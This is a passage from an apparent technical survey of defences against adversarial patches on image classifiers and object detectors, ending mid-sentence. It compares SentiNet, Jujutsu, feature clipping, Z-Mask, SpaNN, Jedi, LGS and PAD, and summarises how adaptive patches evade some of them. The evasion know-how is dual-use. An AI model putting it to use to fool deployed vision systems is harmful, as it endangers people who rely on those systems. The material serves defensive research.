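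Chen and colleagues also ran SentiNet on their ImageNet patches. It detected 73.04% of them and raised false alarms on 7.66% of clean images. They blame the subtraction step, which can remove the patch when the masks for different classes overlap. Patch size probably matters too, since their patches covered 5% to 7% of the picture, while the patch in SentiNet's original tests covered about 25%. Li and colleagues also found that SentiNet did worse on their smallest patches. The comparison favours Jujutsu, but it comes from Jujutsu's own developers and provides little evidence about larger patches.

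### Attacks designed against the test

The saliency map is an obvious target for an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. If the map misses the patch, the defender pastes the wrong region onto the clean images and the model's predictions don't change.

Chou and colleagues trained patches to fool the classifier while staying off the Grad-CAM map, giving the first goal weight α and the second weight 1 − α. For each value of α, they made 40 patches and tried each on 100 images, counting a patch as hidden if less than half of it overlapped with the Grad-CAM region. Patches that hid better fooled the classifier less often, and even at the best setting, only about 10% of attempts both hid the patch and fooled the classifier. Attempts to move the hot area of the map to a distant part of the picture also failed unless the attacker could alter the whole image.

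Chou and colleagues mostly reasoned about attacks on SentiNet's other stages instead of testing them. For example, a patch might contain a smaller region that looks like a second class, which would make SentiNet subtract part of the patch from the patch's mask. They think such a patch would be very hard to make, but they didn't try.

Chou and colleagues' own measurements show a way around SentiNet. Partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image fell on the clean side of the boundary and still worked about 90% of the time. Chou and colleagues consider objects that large to be outside SentiNet's scope. A person would easily notice a patch that fills a third of the picture, but there may be no one checking the images.

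Against Jujutsu, Chen and colleagues trained patches to maximise

E[ log Pr(ŷ | x′) − β‖M̂*‖² ]

The first part is the usual objective for a universal patch, where x′ is the attacked image. The second part penalises high values in M̂*, the region of the saliency map that lies over the patch. Average success fell from 99% without the defence to 4.9% with it. However, this attack is extremely slow because every training step computes a saliency map several times. To make it feasible, the experiment used 200 training images instead of 2,000 and averaged the map over 5 noisy copies instead of 50. One patch for Place365 still took 18 days, compared with an estimated 540 days for the full version. An attacker with more computing power or a faster approximation of the map might well do better than 4.9%.

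A second attack targeted the repair. If Jujutsu erases a random half of the box, an attacker can train a patch to work with half of its pixels missing. Such patches succeeded between 28% and about 60% of the time, depending on the images. Erasing the whole box reduced their average success rate from 48% to 22%.

### Whether a hidden patch can stay universal

Chou and colleagues claim, based on their experiment, that an attacker who lowers a patch's saliency far enough to escape SentiNet also makes it fail on most other images. Jujutsu's results fit this claim, and so do those of Li and colleagues, who attacked the saliency step of their own detector, TaintRadar. The more weight their attack put on misleading the saliency map, the less often it fooled the classifier. Zheng and colleagues similarly conclude that, for object detectors, defences based on properties that patches generally share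 resisted adaptive attacks relatively well.

The best evidence against the claim comes from Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*. To test whether Grad-CAM is reliable, they trained patches to minimise the usual loss plus the share of Grad-CAM's heat that fell on the patch. The patches covered about 8% of the picture, so a map that spread its heat evenly would put about 8% of it there.

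Patches made separately for each ImageNet photograph worked less often when they were hidden. An ordinary patch drew 76.26% of the heat and worked 99.98% of the time, while a hidden one drew 6.80% and worked 77.88% of the time. On two other networks, the hidden patches worked in more than 90% of images.

The researchers then made 20 universal patches, one for each class in the smaller PASCAL VOC collection, and tested them on new images. The hidden versions drew at most 3.7% of the heat in the Grad-CAM maps. Seventeen of the 20 worked more than 90% of the time, and their average success was about 94%, compared with 99% for ordinary patches. The "cow" patch worked only 34.3% of the time. The network under attack had even been specially trained to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate.

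Some patches were hard to see on the heat map even though they weren't designed to be. One patch made the classifier label 92.6% of images "bus", yet 0.0% of the map's heat fell on it. Karmon and colleagues had found something similar when they looked for the pixels responsible for a patch's effect, and their search often pointed to pixels outside the patch.

Subramanya and colleagues did not test their patches against SentiNet, so their results don't prove that the patches would beat it. SentiNet's subtraction step and choice of network might change the outcome. They also kept each patch in a fixed corner, which makes the attacker's task easier than it is with a printed sticker, and their network had only 20 classes. The teams' results may also differ partly because they put different amounts of effort into their attacks. Developers who attack their own defence have less reason to keep improving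 the attack than someone whose paper depends on its success.

Even so, the claim seems too strong, because it treats heat on a map and effect on other images as the same thing. A universal patch must affect other images by definition, but it can apparently do so with most of its heat gone. The hidden patches would probably still take over clean images if the defender pasted them there, but the map gives the defender no reason to cut them out.

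A defender could therefore keep the transplant test and rely less on the map. One way is to use several kinds of map. When Subramanya and colleagues switched to a map made by sliding a small black box over the picture and measuring how much the score drops, their hidden patches drew 31.59% of the heat, well above the 8% expected by chance. Another way is to transplant every part of the picture in turn. With a grid of 7 by 7 regions and two clean images, this would take 98 extra runs of the classifier per frame, and each extra region tested could raise a false alarm.

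A fixed saliency threshold, such as SentiNet's 15%, makes a patch easier to hide. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) points out that the best threshold varies with the network, the images and the attack, and that an attacker who knows the threshold can design a patch to avoid detection at that value.

### Patches and objects that the test misjudges

The test can miss input-specific patches. Li and colleagues measured how quickly SentiNet's performance falls as patches become more specific. They made toaster patches from 1, 4 or 16 images, placed them in the bottom right corner of new pictures and recorded the share of successful attacks that SentiNet detected.

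| Images used to make the patch | Small patch | Medium patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.33% | 81.28% | 57.25% |
| 4 | 78.38% | 99.48% | 97.49% |
| 16 | 87.93% | 100.00% | 99.75% |

Even patches made from a single image often took over other images, so SentiNet caught half or more of them. Most patches made from as few as four images were easy to detect. To escape the test, an attacker has to counter this tendency by fitting the patch closely to its scene.

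An attacker can evade this test with a pattern that works on only one person's face. Li and colleagues made eyeglasses with a printed pattern that caused a face recognition network to mistake the wearer for the actor A.J. Buckley, with a separate pair for each of 20 people. The glasses worked in 978 of 1,000 pictures, but SentiNet flagged only 0.72% of those because the pattern had almost no effect on anyone else's face. TaintRadar, which doesn't use other images, caught 73.42% of the same attacks by covering the critical region and checking how far the predicted label fell in the classifier's ranking.

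The test also depends on the attacker wanting one particular wrong label. SentiNet and Jujutsu both check whether pasting the region onto other images gives them the same label. An attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong can use a patch that gets a cat labeled as a fox and a bus as a tram, which this check would miss. Chen and colleagues tried to adapt Jujutsu to such attacks by skipping the pasting step and repairing every image. This recovered the right label in 55.15% of attacked images but raised false alarms on 44% of clean ones. Hiding attacks on object detectors are similarly difficult because they produce no wrong label. A defender would have to paste the region onto pictures of people and count how many people the detector no longer finds.

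Detection usually still works when an image contains several patches, provided that each one works alone. In a test with two toaster patches, SentiNet's mask covered both in 97.4% of cases. Jujutsu's single box can't do that, so Chen and colleagues made it find, test and repair one region after another until nothing suspicious remained. It then detected about 96% of attacks with two patches and 97% of those with three. Recovery declined more than detection did. The repaired images got the right label in 73.11% of cases with two patches and 46.98% with three.

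Stickers that work only in combination would be harder to catch. Eykholt and colleagues optimised the black and white stickers on their stop sign together, for one type of sign, and a defender who transplanted just one might see no effect. Chou and colleagues list both disjoint patches and patches for specific images as open problems for SentiNet.

Large ordinary objects cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Brown and colleagues noted that a large enough photograph of a real toaster will also make a classifier label an image "toaster", and Chou and colleagues ask what then counts as an attack. Jujutsu can raise false alarms on small objects that fit entirely inside its box, such as a bird. Chen and colleagues think this is why its first stage raised more false alarms on ImageNet and ImageNette than on faces or scenes, where the box usually contains only part of what the classifier needs.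 The repair then removes most of these alarms, but not when erasing the box removes the whole bird.

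## Detecting the activity a patch causes inside the network

SentiNet missed nearly all of the adversarial eyeglasses that Li and colleagues made, because each pair had almost no effect on the network's answer when placed on anyone else's face. But the glasses still had to change the answer for their wearer, and a defender can look for signs of that change inside the network. This doesn't require transplanting the patch onto other images, so it might also work on input-specific patches, but it does require patches to cause stronger activity than ordinary objects do.

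### Why a small patch needs strong activity

A convolutional classifier applies small filters to an image, layer after layer. The last of these layers outputs a grid, and each position in the grid holds a feature vector, a list of numbers with one entry per feature map. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, analysed the many networks that average these vectors over the whole grid before choosing a class. In such a network, the score for class y is

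F(y) = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ · w_y + b_y

Here fᵢ is the feature vector at position i, n is the number of positions, w_y is a vector of weights for the class and b_y is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

A small patch changes only a few of the feature vectors, because a pixel's influence is concentrated around its own position and falls off like a bell curve, even though it can in principle reach a large part of the grid. Most of the vectors therefore still represent the original scene and support the right class. The patch can change the predicted class only if the few vectors near it outweigh all the others in the average.

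Let cᵢ be the change that the patch makes to the vector at position i, and let fᵢ now be the vector in the clean image. After some simplifications, Yu and colleagues' condition for a successful attack comes to

√2 Σᵢ ‖cᵢ‖ > Σᵢ ‖fᵢ‖

The bars mean the norm, or length, of a vector. Suppose the grid has 7 by 7 positions and the patch spreads its effect evenly over ten of them. The change at each of those positions must then be at least 49/(10√2), or about 3.5, times as long as the average clean vector. If the effect covers 25 positions, it need only be about 1.4 times as long.

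The condition is an estimate because it rests on two idealised assumptions, which bias it in opposite directions. The factor √2 assumes that the patch pushes the features in the best possible direction, towards the target class and away from the true one. Real patches push less effectively, so they need more activity. The right-hand side assumes that the clean features point exactly towards the true class, which overstates what the patch has to overcome.

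Even so, the estimate fits the measurements well. For patches covering 5% of the image on ResNet-50, a common classifier, Yu and colleagues calculated that the largest change should be at least 2.2 times the average clean norm, and this held for 99.2% of the test images. The average ratio increased with depth, from 1.05 in an early part of the network to 3.39 at the last convolutional layer.

A universal patch has to work in any scene. According to Yu and colleagues, the change it causes in the final features hardly depends on the image, so a defender can expect much the same response each time. Universal noise spread over a whole image also seems to act through particular parts of the network. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019), removing the noise's effect from the most susceptible half of a layer's filters restored at least 84% of the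 normal accuracy of the classifier VGG-16.

### Clipping strong features

Yu and colleagues' defence, feature norm clipping, limits how long any feature vector can be:

gᵢ = (fᵢ / ‖fᵢ‖) × min(‖fᵢ‖, α m)

Here fᵢ is a vector in the image the network receives, gᵢ is the vector passed to the next layer, m is the average norm over the grid, and α sets the limit. Clipping shortens vectors that exceed the limit without changing their direction. For example, if 45 positions have a norm of 10 and four positions under a patch have a norm of 40, the average is about 12.4. With α at 1, clipping cuts the sum of the four patch norms from 160 to about 50 and leaves the sum of the other 45 at 450.

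The defence clips features after each block of layers, so the patch's effect has less chance to grow with depth. Clipping adds no parameters to train, but the defender has to run the training data through the network again to update its normalisation statistics. Clipping increases the computation in ResNet-50 by about 5%.

The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures that three networks classified correctly, with α set to 1.1 and patches of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced. The attacker knew about the clipping and trained the patches against the clipped network.

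| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, clipped | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 0.3 | 59.6 |
| Inception-V3 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 59.6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6 | 65.5 | 4.7 | 49.5 |

In the same test, PatchGuard kept ResNet-50 at 33.8% accuracy under attack. Clipping can fail when the real object has weak features. Yu and colleagues show this with a picture of chocolate sauce, where the patch still caused a wrong prediction after clipping.

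Clipping does not flag attacked images, and it also shortens strong vectors in clean images, which probably explains the lower accuracy on them. But a detector could use the vectors' norms. When Yu and colleagues plotted the largest norm in each image, they found a clear gap between clean and attacked images.

Clipping also worked on patches made for a single image, which can escape the transplant test. With α at 1.0, ResNet-50 classified 50.6% of these attacked images correctly, compared with 58.3% for universal patches. Yu and colleagues had not expected their analysis to apply here and don't explain the result. It is probably because a patch made for one image still has to outweigh the rest of the grid, though fitting it to the scene may make this easier.

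### Comparing activity with clean images

A detector needs a baseline for normal activity. *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) presents HyperNeuron, a real-time method that looks for neurons with suspiciously high activity in both image classification and object detection. According to *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022), HyperNeuron adds up the activity of the neurons in one layer and compares the total with a threshold. The total can show that an image is suspicious, but not where the patch is.

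Rossolini and colleagues designed Z-Mask to find the patch as well. It starts by converting each value h in a chosen layer into a Z-score:

z = (h − μ) / σ

Each feature map has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, computed from 500 clean images. If a feature map normally averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6 has a Z-score of 8.

Single neurons can be very active in clean images too, so Z-Mask looks for whole areas of high activity. It averages the Z-scores over large windows and then over smaller ones, and multiplies each result by the previous one. Averaging over the large windows weakens isolated peaks, and the smaller windows sharpen the outline of a large active area.

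Z-Mask does this for several layers and combines the results into two heat maps, one from layers near the input and one from deeper layers. The shallow map shows the outline of an active area well but often highlights harmless objects too. The deep map is coarse but better at separating patches from harmless objects. Z-Mask therefore uses the deep map to select a region and the shallow map to trace its outline. If the average activity in the outlined area exceeds a threshold, Z-Mask raises an alarm and blacks out the area.

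In a test on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, digital patches of 200 by 200 pixels cut the average precision (AP) of the object detector Faster R-CNN from 35.7 to 16.4. AP here is averaged over object classes and several overlap thresholds. Z-Mask raised AP on the patched images to 30.0 and did not change it on clean images. A same-sized square of random noise lowered the undefended detector's AP to 30.8, so most of the loss remaining with Z-Mask probably came from covering part of the picture.

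Rossolini and colleagues also tested detection on APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Z-Mask scored 0.986 on Faster R-CNN and 0.987 on RetinaNet, another object detector. HyperNeuron scored 0.975 and 0.980.

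These scores may be too high, because the clean images came from COCO, not APRICOT. The two collections could differ in scenery, cameras or lighting, and any such difference might help a detector separate them. Photographs of the APRICOT scenes without their patches would make a better control.

### A signature of patches that hide people

A signature is a measurable property that the patches of a known attack method share. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, found one in patches that hide people from YOLO, made with Thys and colleagues' method. They computed a Grad-CAM map for the class "person", and the patch usually had the highest scores in the picture, although they had expected it to count as evidence against a person. This happened both in digital images and in photographs of printed patches. A patch made to hide a dog likewise scored high for "dog".

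The explanation seems to be that the attacker optimises these patches to lower YOLO's objectness score, which is separate from the class score. For 50.3% of patch pixels, a change that lowered objectness also raised the Grad-CAM score for "person", compared with only 7.93% of other pixels. Liang and colleagues suggest that the patch may create a phantom person in front of the real one and so disrupt detection.

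One defence ranks the pixels by Grad-CAM score, paints the top 15% grey and runs YOLO on the result. This takes about 85 milliseconds per image. In one example, YOLO missed the person when the defence painted less than 10% or more than 30% of the pixels. Some of the grey usually falls on the person, but YOLO can often recognise someone from a small part of the body.

Liang and colleagues tested the filter on 50 attacked and 50 clean images. Without it, YOLO found the person in every clean image but in none of the attacked ones. Adding the filter let YOLO find the person in 46 of the attacked images and still in every clean one.

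Liang and colleagues then tried to defeat their own filter. They adjusted finished patches to lower their Grad-CAM scores while still hiding the person, and allowed for the detail and brightness a patch loses in printing. Of the 50 modified patches, 28 evaded the filter, and the researchers think further tuning would increase that number. They concluded that a signature of this kind is specific to one attack, and then developed a slower test that needs no signature.

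The sample was only 50 images, partly because each patch took about six hours to make. If the images were a random sample of such attacks, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 81% to 97% for the filter's success rate and 42% to 69% for the evasion rate. The filter caused no failures on 50 clean images, but it could make YOLO miss people in up to about 6% of clean images in general. The drop from 46 successes to 22 is too large to be due to chance, but the rates could be quite different for other detectors or scenes.

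### Using many thresholds at once

Liang and colleagues' filter has one fixed threshold, but SpaNN, by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, uses 20. It adds up the feature maps of a layer near the input to get one map of activity, then applies thresholds from 0% to 95% of the map's highest value.

This works because a patch raises the highest value. Suppose ordinary objects in a picture reach an activity of 10 and a patch reaches 30. A threshold of 50% of the highest value is then 5 in the clean picture and 15 in the attacked one, where only the patch exceeds it. As the threshold rises, the number of active neurons therefore falls sooner in attacked pictures than in clean ones. Adding a second or third patch of similar strength doesn't change this much.

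At each threshold, SpaNN groups neighbouring active neurons into clusters. It records the number of active neurons, the number of clusters, the average distance between neurons in the same cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network then classifies the image as attacked or clean based on how these four values change across thresholds. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained this network with one patch per attacked object or image and tested it with up to four.

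The table shows the percentage of images each method judged correctly, counting only attacks that fooled the model. Half of the images were clean, so guessing would score 50%. The attacks target an object detector on Pascal VOC and INRIA (a set of pedestrian photographs), and a classifier on ImageNet. Themis is the system that uses optical flow to follow a patch through a video.

| Images | Patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
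|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 1 per person | 90.2 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| INRIA | 2 per person | 95.1 | 92.6 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Pascal VOC | 1 per object | 86.1 | 80.5 | 65.2 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |

SpaNN's clearest advantage is on ImageNet pictures with several patches. Themis assumes at most one patch, and its accuracy falls nearly to chance when there are four. The comparison on INRIA is weaker evidence because the patch fooled the detector in only 66 of the 288 test images. The first row therefore covers 132 images, and SpaNN's lead over Themis is three images.

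Each ImageNet patch was made for a particular image, and SpaNN detected test patches it had not seen in training, so patches with different patterns can share an internal response. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained SpaNN without any examples of patches, using only clean images and random curves. Its accuracy on single ImageNet patches was then 93.8%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. On Pascal VOC, accuracy fell further, from 95.7% to 84.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because they include attacks that failed to fool the model, and the VOC test used Thys and colleagues' patches.

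SpaNN's main limitation is that the defender has to retrain it for each network and type of image. Its running time grows with the number of thresholds but not with the number of patches. Using 10 thresholds gave nearly the same accuracy as using 20.

*Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) added a repair stage to this method. After an alarm, it starts with the highest threshold, fills in the most active areas from the surrounding pixels and runs the model again. It then lowers the threshold step by step, which enlarges the repaired area. With a classifier, it stops when the label changes. With an object detector, it adds any new objects that appear and continues until the repair would cover half of the picture.

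On ImageNet, Saliuitl restored the original answer in 88.7% of successful attacks with one patch, 85.4% with two and 84.4% with four. It made a correct answer wrong on fewer than 1% of clean images. On INRIA, it restored the missing detections in 59.1% of attacked images with one patch per person and 38.7% with two. With triangular patches, recovery on ImageNet fell to 50.7%, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues suspect is because the network's filters are square.

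They chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result for each type of attack and tuned the competing methods similarly. The comparison may therefore be fair, but a camera in use would need a single threshold for all attacks, so its results would probably be worse.

### Adaptive attacks on the activity detectors

Rossolini and colleagues attacked Z-Mask with patches trained both to disrupt the model and to escape detection, varying the weight given to each goal. In their reported results for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, the patches that escaped detection entirely did no harm, and no patch in the attack did more damage to the defended network than ordinary patches had done.

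Byrd Victorica and colleagues ran similar tests on SpaNN and Saliuitl, using patches meant to hide people in INRIA images. They trained five patches at each of seven weights for evasion, from 0 to 0.95. As the weight increased, SpaNN detected fewer patches, but the patches' success at hiding people fell even faster. Saliuitl's recovery rate also fell, again with a large drop in the attack's success.

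The strength of these tests depends on how the attack handles the thresholds and clusters. Attackers improve a patch in small steps, but a small change to one pixel usually doesn't change the number of clusters. An attack that replaced the thresholding and clustering with a good smooth approximation might do better.

The patches trained against SpaNN also lowered the detection rates of Themis and Jedi, by far more than the developers of those systems had reported for adaptive attacks. Part of this drop is harmless, because Themis raised an alarm in this test only if covering a region changed the model's output, so it could not detect a patch that had stopped working. But the result is also a reason to be cautious about adaptive tests that developers run on their own defences, including the tests of SpaNN.

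### Which signatures are cheap to remove

An attacker can easily remove a signature if the patch works without it. The high Grad-CAM score for "person" appears to be this kind of signature, since the attacker only wants to lower objectness. Liang and colleagues did not measure how much worse their modified patches were at hiding people, but 28 of the 50 still hid the person with the filter in place. Subramanya and colleagues' universal patches also kept most of their effect on a classifier after losing most of their Grad-CAM heat.

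Sharp contrast between neighbouring pixels also seems easy for an attacker to avoid. Yu and colleagues tested Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence that suppresses areas with such contrast, against patches trained with the defence in place. ResNet-50 classified only 1.0% of the attacked images correctly, hardly better than the 0.3% with no defence.

Strong internal activity is harder to remove because it is how a small patch outweighs the rest of the picture. In tests that support the mathematical argument, patches trained against clipping did much less damage than patches on an undefended network, and patches trained to evade Z-Mask or SpaNN lost much of their effect.

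An attacker still has some ways to avoid causing unusual activity. A larger patch can spread its effect over more of the grid, so it needs less activity at each position. When Yu and colleagues stretched a patch to more than 44% of the picture's width without changing its area, accuracy with clipping fell from 58.3% to 55.4%. A plain sticker may not need unusual activity. If Etim and Szefer's black rectangles work by hiding the sign, they remove the evidence for the right answer, so there is little left for them to outweigh.

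Hiding attacks also fit the argument less well. YOLOv2 does not average its features over the whole picture, so a hiding patch only has to lower the scores of the boxes around one person. SpaNN still detected most of these patches, but was less accurate on them than on patches against a classifier.

All of these results come from convolutional networks, where a patch mainly affects nearby features. Vision transformers can combine information from distant parts of a picture in every layer, so a patch's effect may spread further. Byrd Victorica and colleagues leave extending Saliuitl to transformers for future work.

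## Measuring entropy, edges and texture in the image

A defender can also examine the pixels before the model processes them. Such a test works with any model, including a transformer, and needs no access to its weights. It relies on patches having textures that are rare in photographs.

### Why optimised patches look busy

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. A pixel of blue sky, for example, is probably next to another of almost the same blue. When an attacker optimises a patch only to change the model's output, the optimisation changes each pixel in whichever direction helps the attack. Neighbouring pixels can therefore end up with very different colours unless the attacker adds a penalty on these differences, such as Thys and colleagues' total variation term.

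*Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) compares the entropy of 50-by-50-pixel pieces of various patches with that of random crops of the same size from photographs. The mean entropy of the patches was about 30% higher, though the two groups overlapped slightly. The paper also tracks the entropy of a patch during training with Brown and colleagues' method. The patch started as a uniform square, and its entropy soon passed the average for photographs and came close to that of random noise.

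Most defences of this kind slide a small window across the image, compute a statistic at each position to make a heat map, and keep the areas above a threshold as a mask. They then cover or repair the masked area and run the model on the result. Such a defence can easily raise an alarm as well. Byrd Victorica and colleagues turned Jedi into a detector by raising an alarm whenever the repair changed the model's answer.

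### Steep changes in brightness

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used the gradient, which measures how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Their method, LGS, computes its size at each position (a, b):

‖∇x(a, b)‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

LGS rescales these values so that the flattest point in the picture gets 0 and the steepest gets 1. It then divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets the values to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less. With g for the values that remain, the output is

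T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg)

where λ sets the strength and λg cannot exceed 1. Despite its name, the method darkens steep areas and does not blur them. With λ at 2.3, a pixel with a g of 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with a g above about 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on the classifier Inception-V3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They used Karmon and colleagues' method to make a separate patch for each picture, and placed it near the picture's border. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly.

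| Patch's share of the picture | No defence | LGS, λ = 1.5 | LGS, λ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 75.61 | 72.72 | 71.05 |
| 2% | 11.00 | 67.68 | 70.90 |
| 3% | 2.79 | 64.13 | 69.84 |
| 4% | 0.78 | 55.67 | 69.37 |

The stronger setting almost cancels the attack but lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 4.6 points. In later tests, LGS took about a tenth of a second or less per image.

The results against adaptive attacks are less convincing. Naseer and colleagues used an attack that runs the defence normally but adjusts the patch as if the defence had left the image unchanged. It succeeded on 18% of 1,000 pictures, compared with 88% without a defence. The drop is probably due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of LGS. The attack's shortcut suits defences that barely alter a picture, but LGS turns much of a noisy patch nearly black, so the attacker's calculations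 are wrong where the patch is. Most of LGS is ordinary arithmetic that an attacker could differentiate directly. Yu and colleagues' adaptive patches defeated LGS almost completely.

LGS handles smoother patches poorly, even when the attacker didn't design them to evade it. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, tested LGS on the object detector YOLOv5 with INRIA's pedestrian photographs. LGS raised person AP from 37.78 to 91.37 against a patch of plain noise, but lowered it from 28.47 to 18.19 against one of Thys and colleagues' printable patches. A printable patch has fewer steep changes, so LGS can remove the outlines of real objects instead.

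### What a denoiser removes

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, looked at the difference between a picture and a cleaned-up copy:

R(x) = x − d(x; σ)

Here d is a denoiser and σ is its estimate of the noise in the picture. The denoiser uses wavelets, which split a picture into a coarse version and several layers of finer detail. It shrinks weak details, which are likely to be noise, then puts the picture back together. The residual R is what the denoiser removed. Averaged over 200 clean pictures, the residual was strongest near the centre, where most of the edges were. In attacked pictures, it was concentrated on the patch.

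A small neural network then decides from the residual whether to raise an alarm. Arvinte and colleagues expected it to miss very small patches, which leave little residual, so they made the system also raise an alarm if the classifier's two highest scores differ by less than a set margin.

They tested the system on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, with rectangular patches whose sides measured 4 to 8 pixels. They trained the detector on weak attacks, in which no pixel could change by more than 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255, and also tested it on stronger ones. The table shows results without the second rule.

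| Largest change allowed per pixel | Attacks that fooled the classifier | False alarms when the detector catches 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 15.89% | 25.75% |
| 16 levels | 25.55% | 6.67% |
| 64 levels | 62.77% | 0.03% |
| No limit | 82.21% | 0.00% |

Blending the patch into the picture therefore makes an attack harder to detect but less likely to fool the classifier. The detector handled tiny patches better than expected. With the second rule in place, it missed only two of 300 successful attacks that changed a single pixel. The residual alone caught 60.33% of them.

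The patch's position matters more. Arvinte and colleagues also considered an attacker who can resubmit a picture with the patch in different places. At the default margin of 3, the detector caught the patch in every position tested on only 8% of pictures. A margin of 8 raised this to about half but caused false alarms on 17% of clean pictures.

With no limit on the change, an adaptive attacker got past both the classifier and the detector in 32.05% of attempts. An otherwise similar attack that ignored the detector fooled the classifier in 46.3% of attempts, but very few of those patches can have escaped the detector, which was 98.55% accurate. When the adaptive attacker could choose the best of 40 positions, 87.8% of the pictures were vulnerable.

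Arvinte and colleagues judged by eye, without measuring it, that the adaptive patches had smoother textures and more gradual changes of colour, and called the results almost natural. The adaptive patches changed the picture by 0.375 on average, measured as the length of the change vector, compared with 0.3 for patches that evaded the detector without knowledge of it. This increase in distortion is modest, and it may not matter for a printed sticker, since its maker doesn't have to stay close to the original pixels.

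### Entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a pixel's value is when only the frequency of each value is known:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of pixels with the k-th brightness value, and the result is in bits. Take a nearly flat block of 4 by 4 pixels, in which 14 pixels have a brightness of 120 and two have 121. The shares are 0.875 and 0.125, so

H = −(0.875 × log₂ 0.875 + 0.125 × log₂ 0.125) ≈ 0.17 + 0.38 ≈ 0.54 bits

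Now take a noisy block in which eight brightness values occur once each and four occur twice each. Its entropy is

H = 8 × (1/16) × 4 + 4 × (1/8) × 3 = 3.5 bits

The most that 16 pixels can reach is 4 bits, when they are all different.

This formula doesn't depend on where the pixels are. Sorting the noisy block's pixels from dark to light produces a fairly smooth ramp in which LGS would detect little, but the entropy is still 3.5 bits. A tiny chessboard of black and white pixels has the strongest possible contrast but an entropy of only 1 bit. A patch that is hard to detect with one of the two measures may therefore be easy to detect with the other.

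Jedi computes the entropy in a window that slides across the picture and keeps the areas above the threshold

t = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy in clean pictures. The defender chooses w₁ according to how much risk is acceptable, and w₂ adapts the threshold to the picture under test. Tarchoun and colleagues found that a fixed threshold did not work well outdoors, where one scene may be much busier than the next.

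The areas above the threshold often cover only part of the patch, and some are harmless. The harmless areas are mostly edges, which produce scattered spots, so Jedi first removes isolated spots. An autoencoder, a small network trained to complete typical patch shapes, then turns what remains into a full mask. Jedi fills the masked area from its surroundings, working inwards from the boundary.

The table shows how often each method's mask had an IoU above 0.5 with the true patch.

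| Pictures | Patch | Jedi | LGS | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Karmon and colleagues' | 87.20% | 44.50% | 10.85% |
| Pascal VOC | Brown and colleagues' | 90.71% | 34.30% | 19.22% |
| CASIA (people indoors) | Thys and colleagues' | 93.49% | 57.25% | not tested |
| INRIA (people outdoors) | Naturalistic | 38.80% | 73.11% | not tested |

Jujutsu's low figures are weak evidence that it missed the patch. It draws a square over about 20% of the picture, and that square cannot reach an IoU of 0.5 with a patch that covers less than 10%, even if the patch lies entirely inside it. LGS has a similar disadvantage because it marks scattered pixels rather than a solid area.

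On ImageNet, the patches cut the classifier's accuracy from 74.10% to 39.26%, and Jedi restored it to 64.34%. On indoor scenes, Jedi raised the object detector's AP from 39.60 to 88.21, close to the 91.47 it reached on clean pictures. On INRIA's busier outdoor scenes, Jedi raised AP only from 12.17 to 28.03, about half the clean figure of 53.22. Jing and colleagues also found Jedi unreliable, which they blame on harmless areas with high entropy.

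Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) used edge detection to look for high-entropy areas. They report an IoU of over 88% on selected images with patches from APRICOT and COCO. This figure does not measure false alarms on clean images.

Tarchoun and colleagues suspect patches inherently need high entropy, because they have to pack a lot of information into a small area. To test this, they trained patches under an entropy limit. Entropy has no useful gradient, so they paused training at intervals and merged similar colours until the patch met the limit. Each time, they kept the version that still fooled the classifier most often. The patches with the lowest limit partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate fell from 64% to 8%.

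Merging colours is a crude way to lower a patch's entropy, and an attacker who optimised a smooth approximation of entropy might weaken the patch less. Etim and Szefer's attacks also worked with plain black rectangles, which have low entropy, though the rectangles were large.

### Regions that do not fit their surroundings

A busy hedge has high entropy, but one part of it resembles the next. Jing and colleagues therefore compare each region with its neighbours. Their method, PAD, looks for two properties they call semantic independence and spatial heterogeneity.

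PAD measures semantic independence with mutual information, which is how much one window reveals about another:

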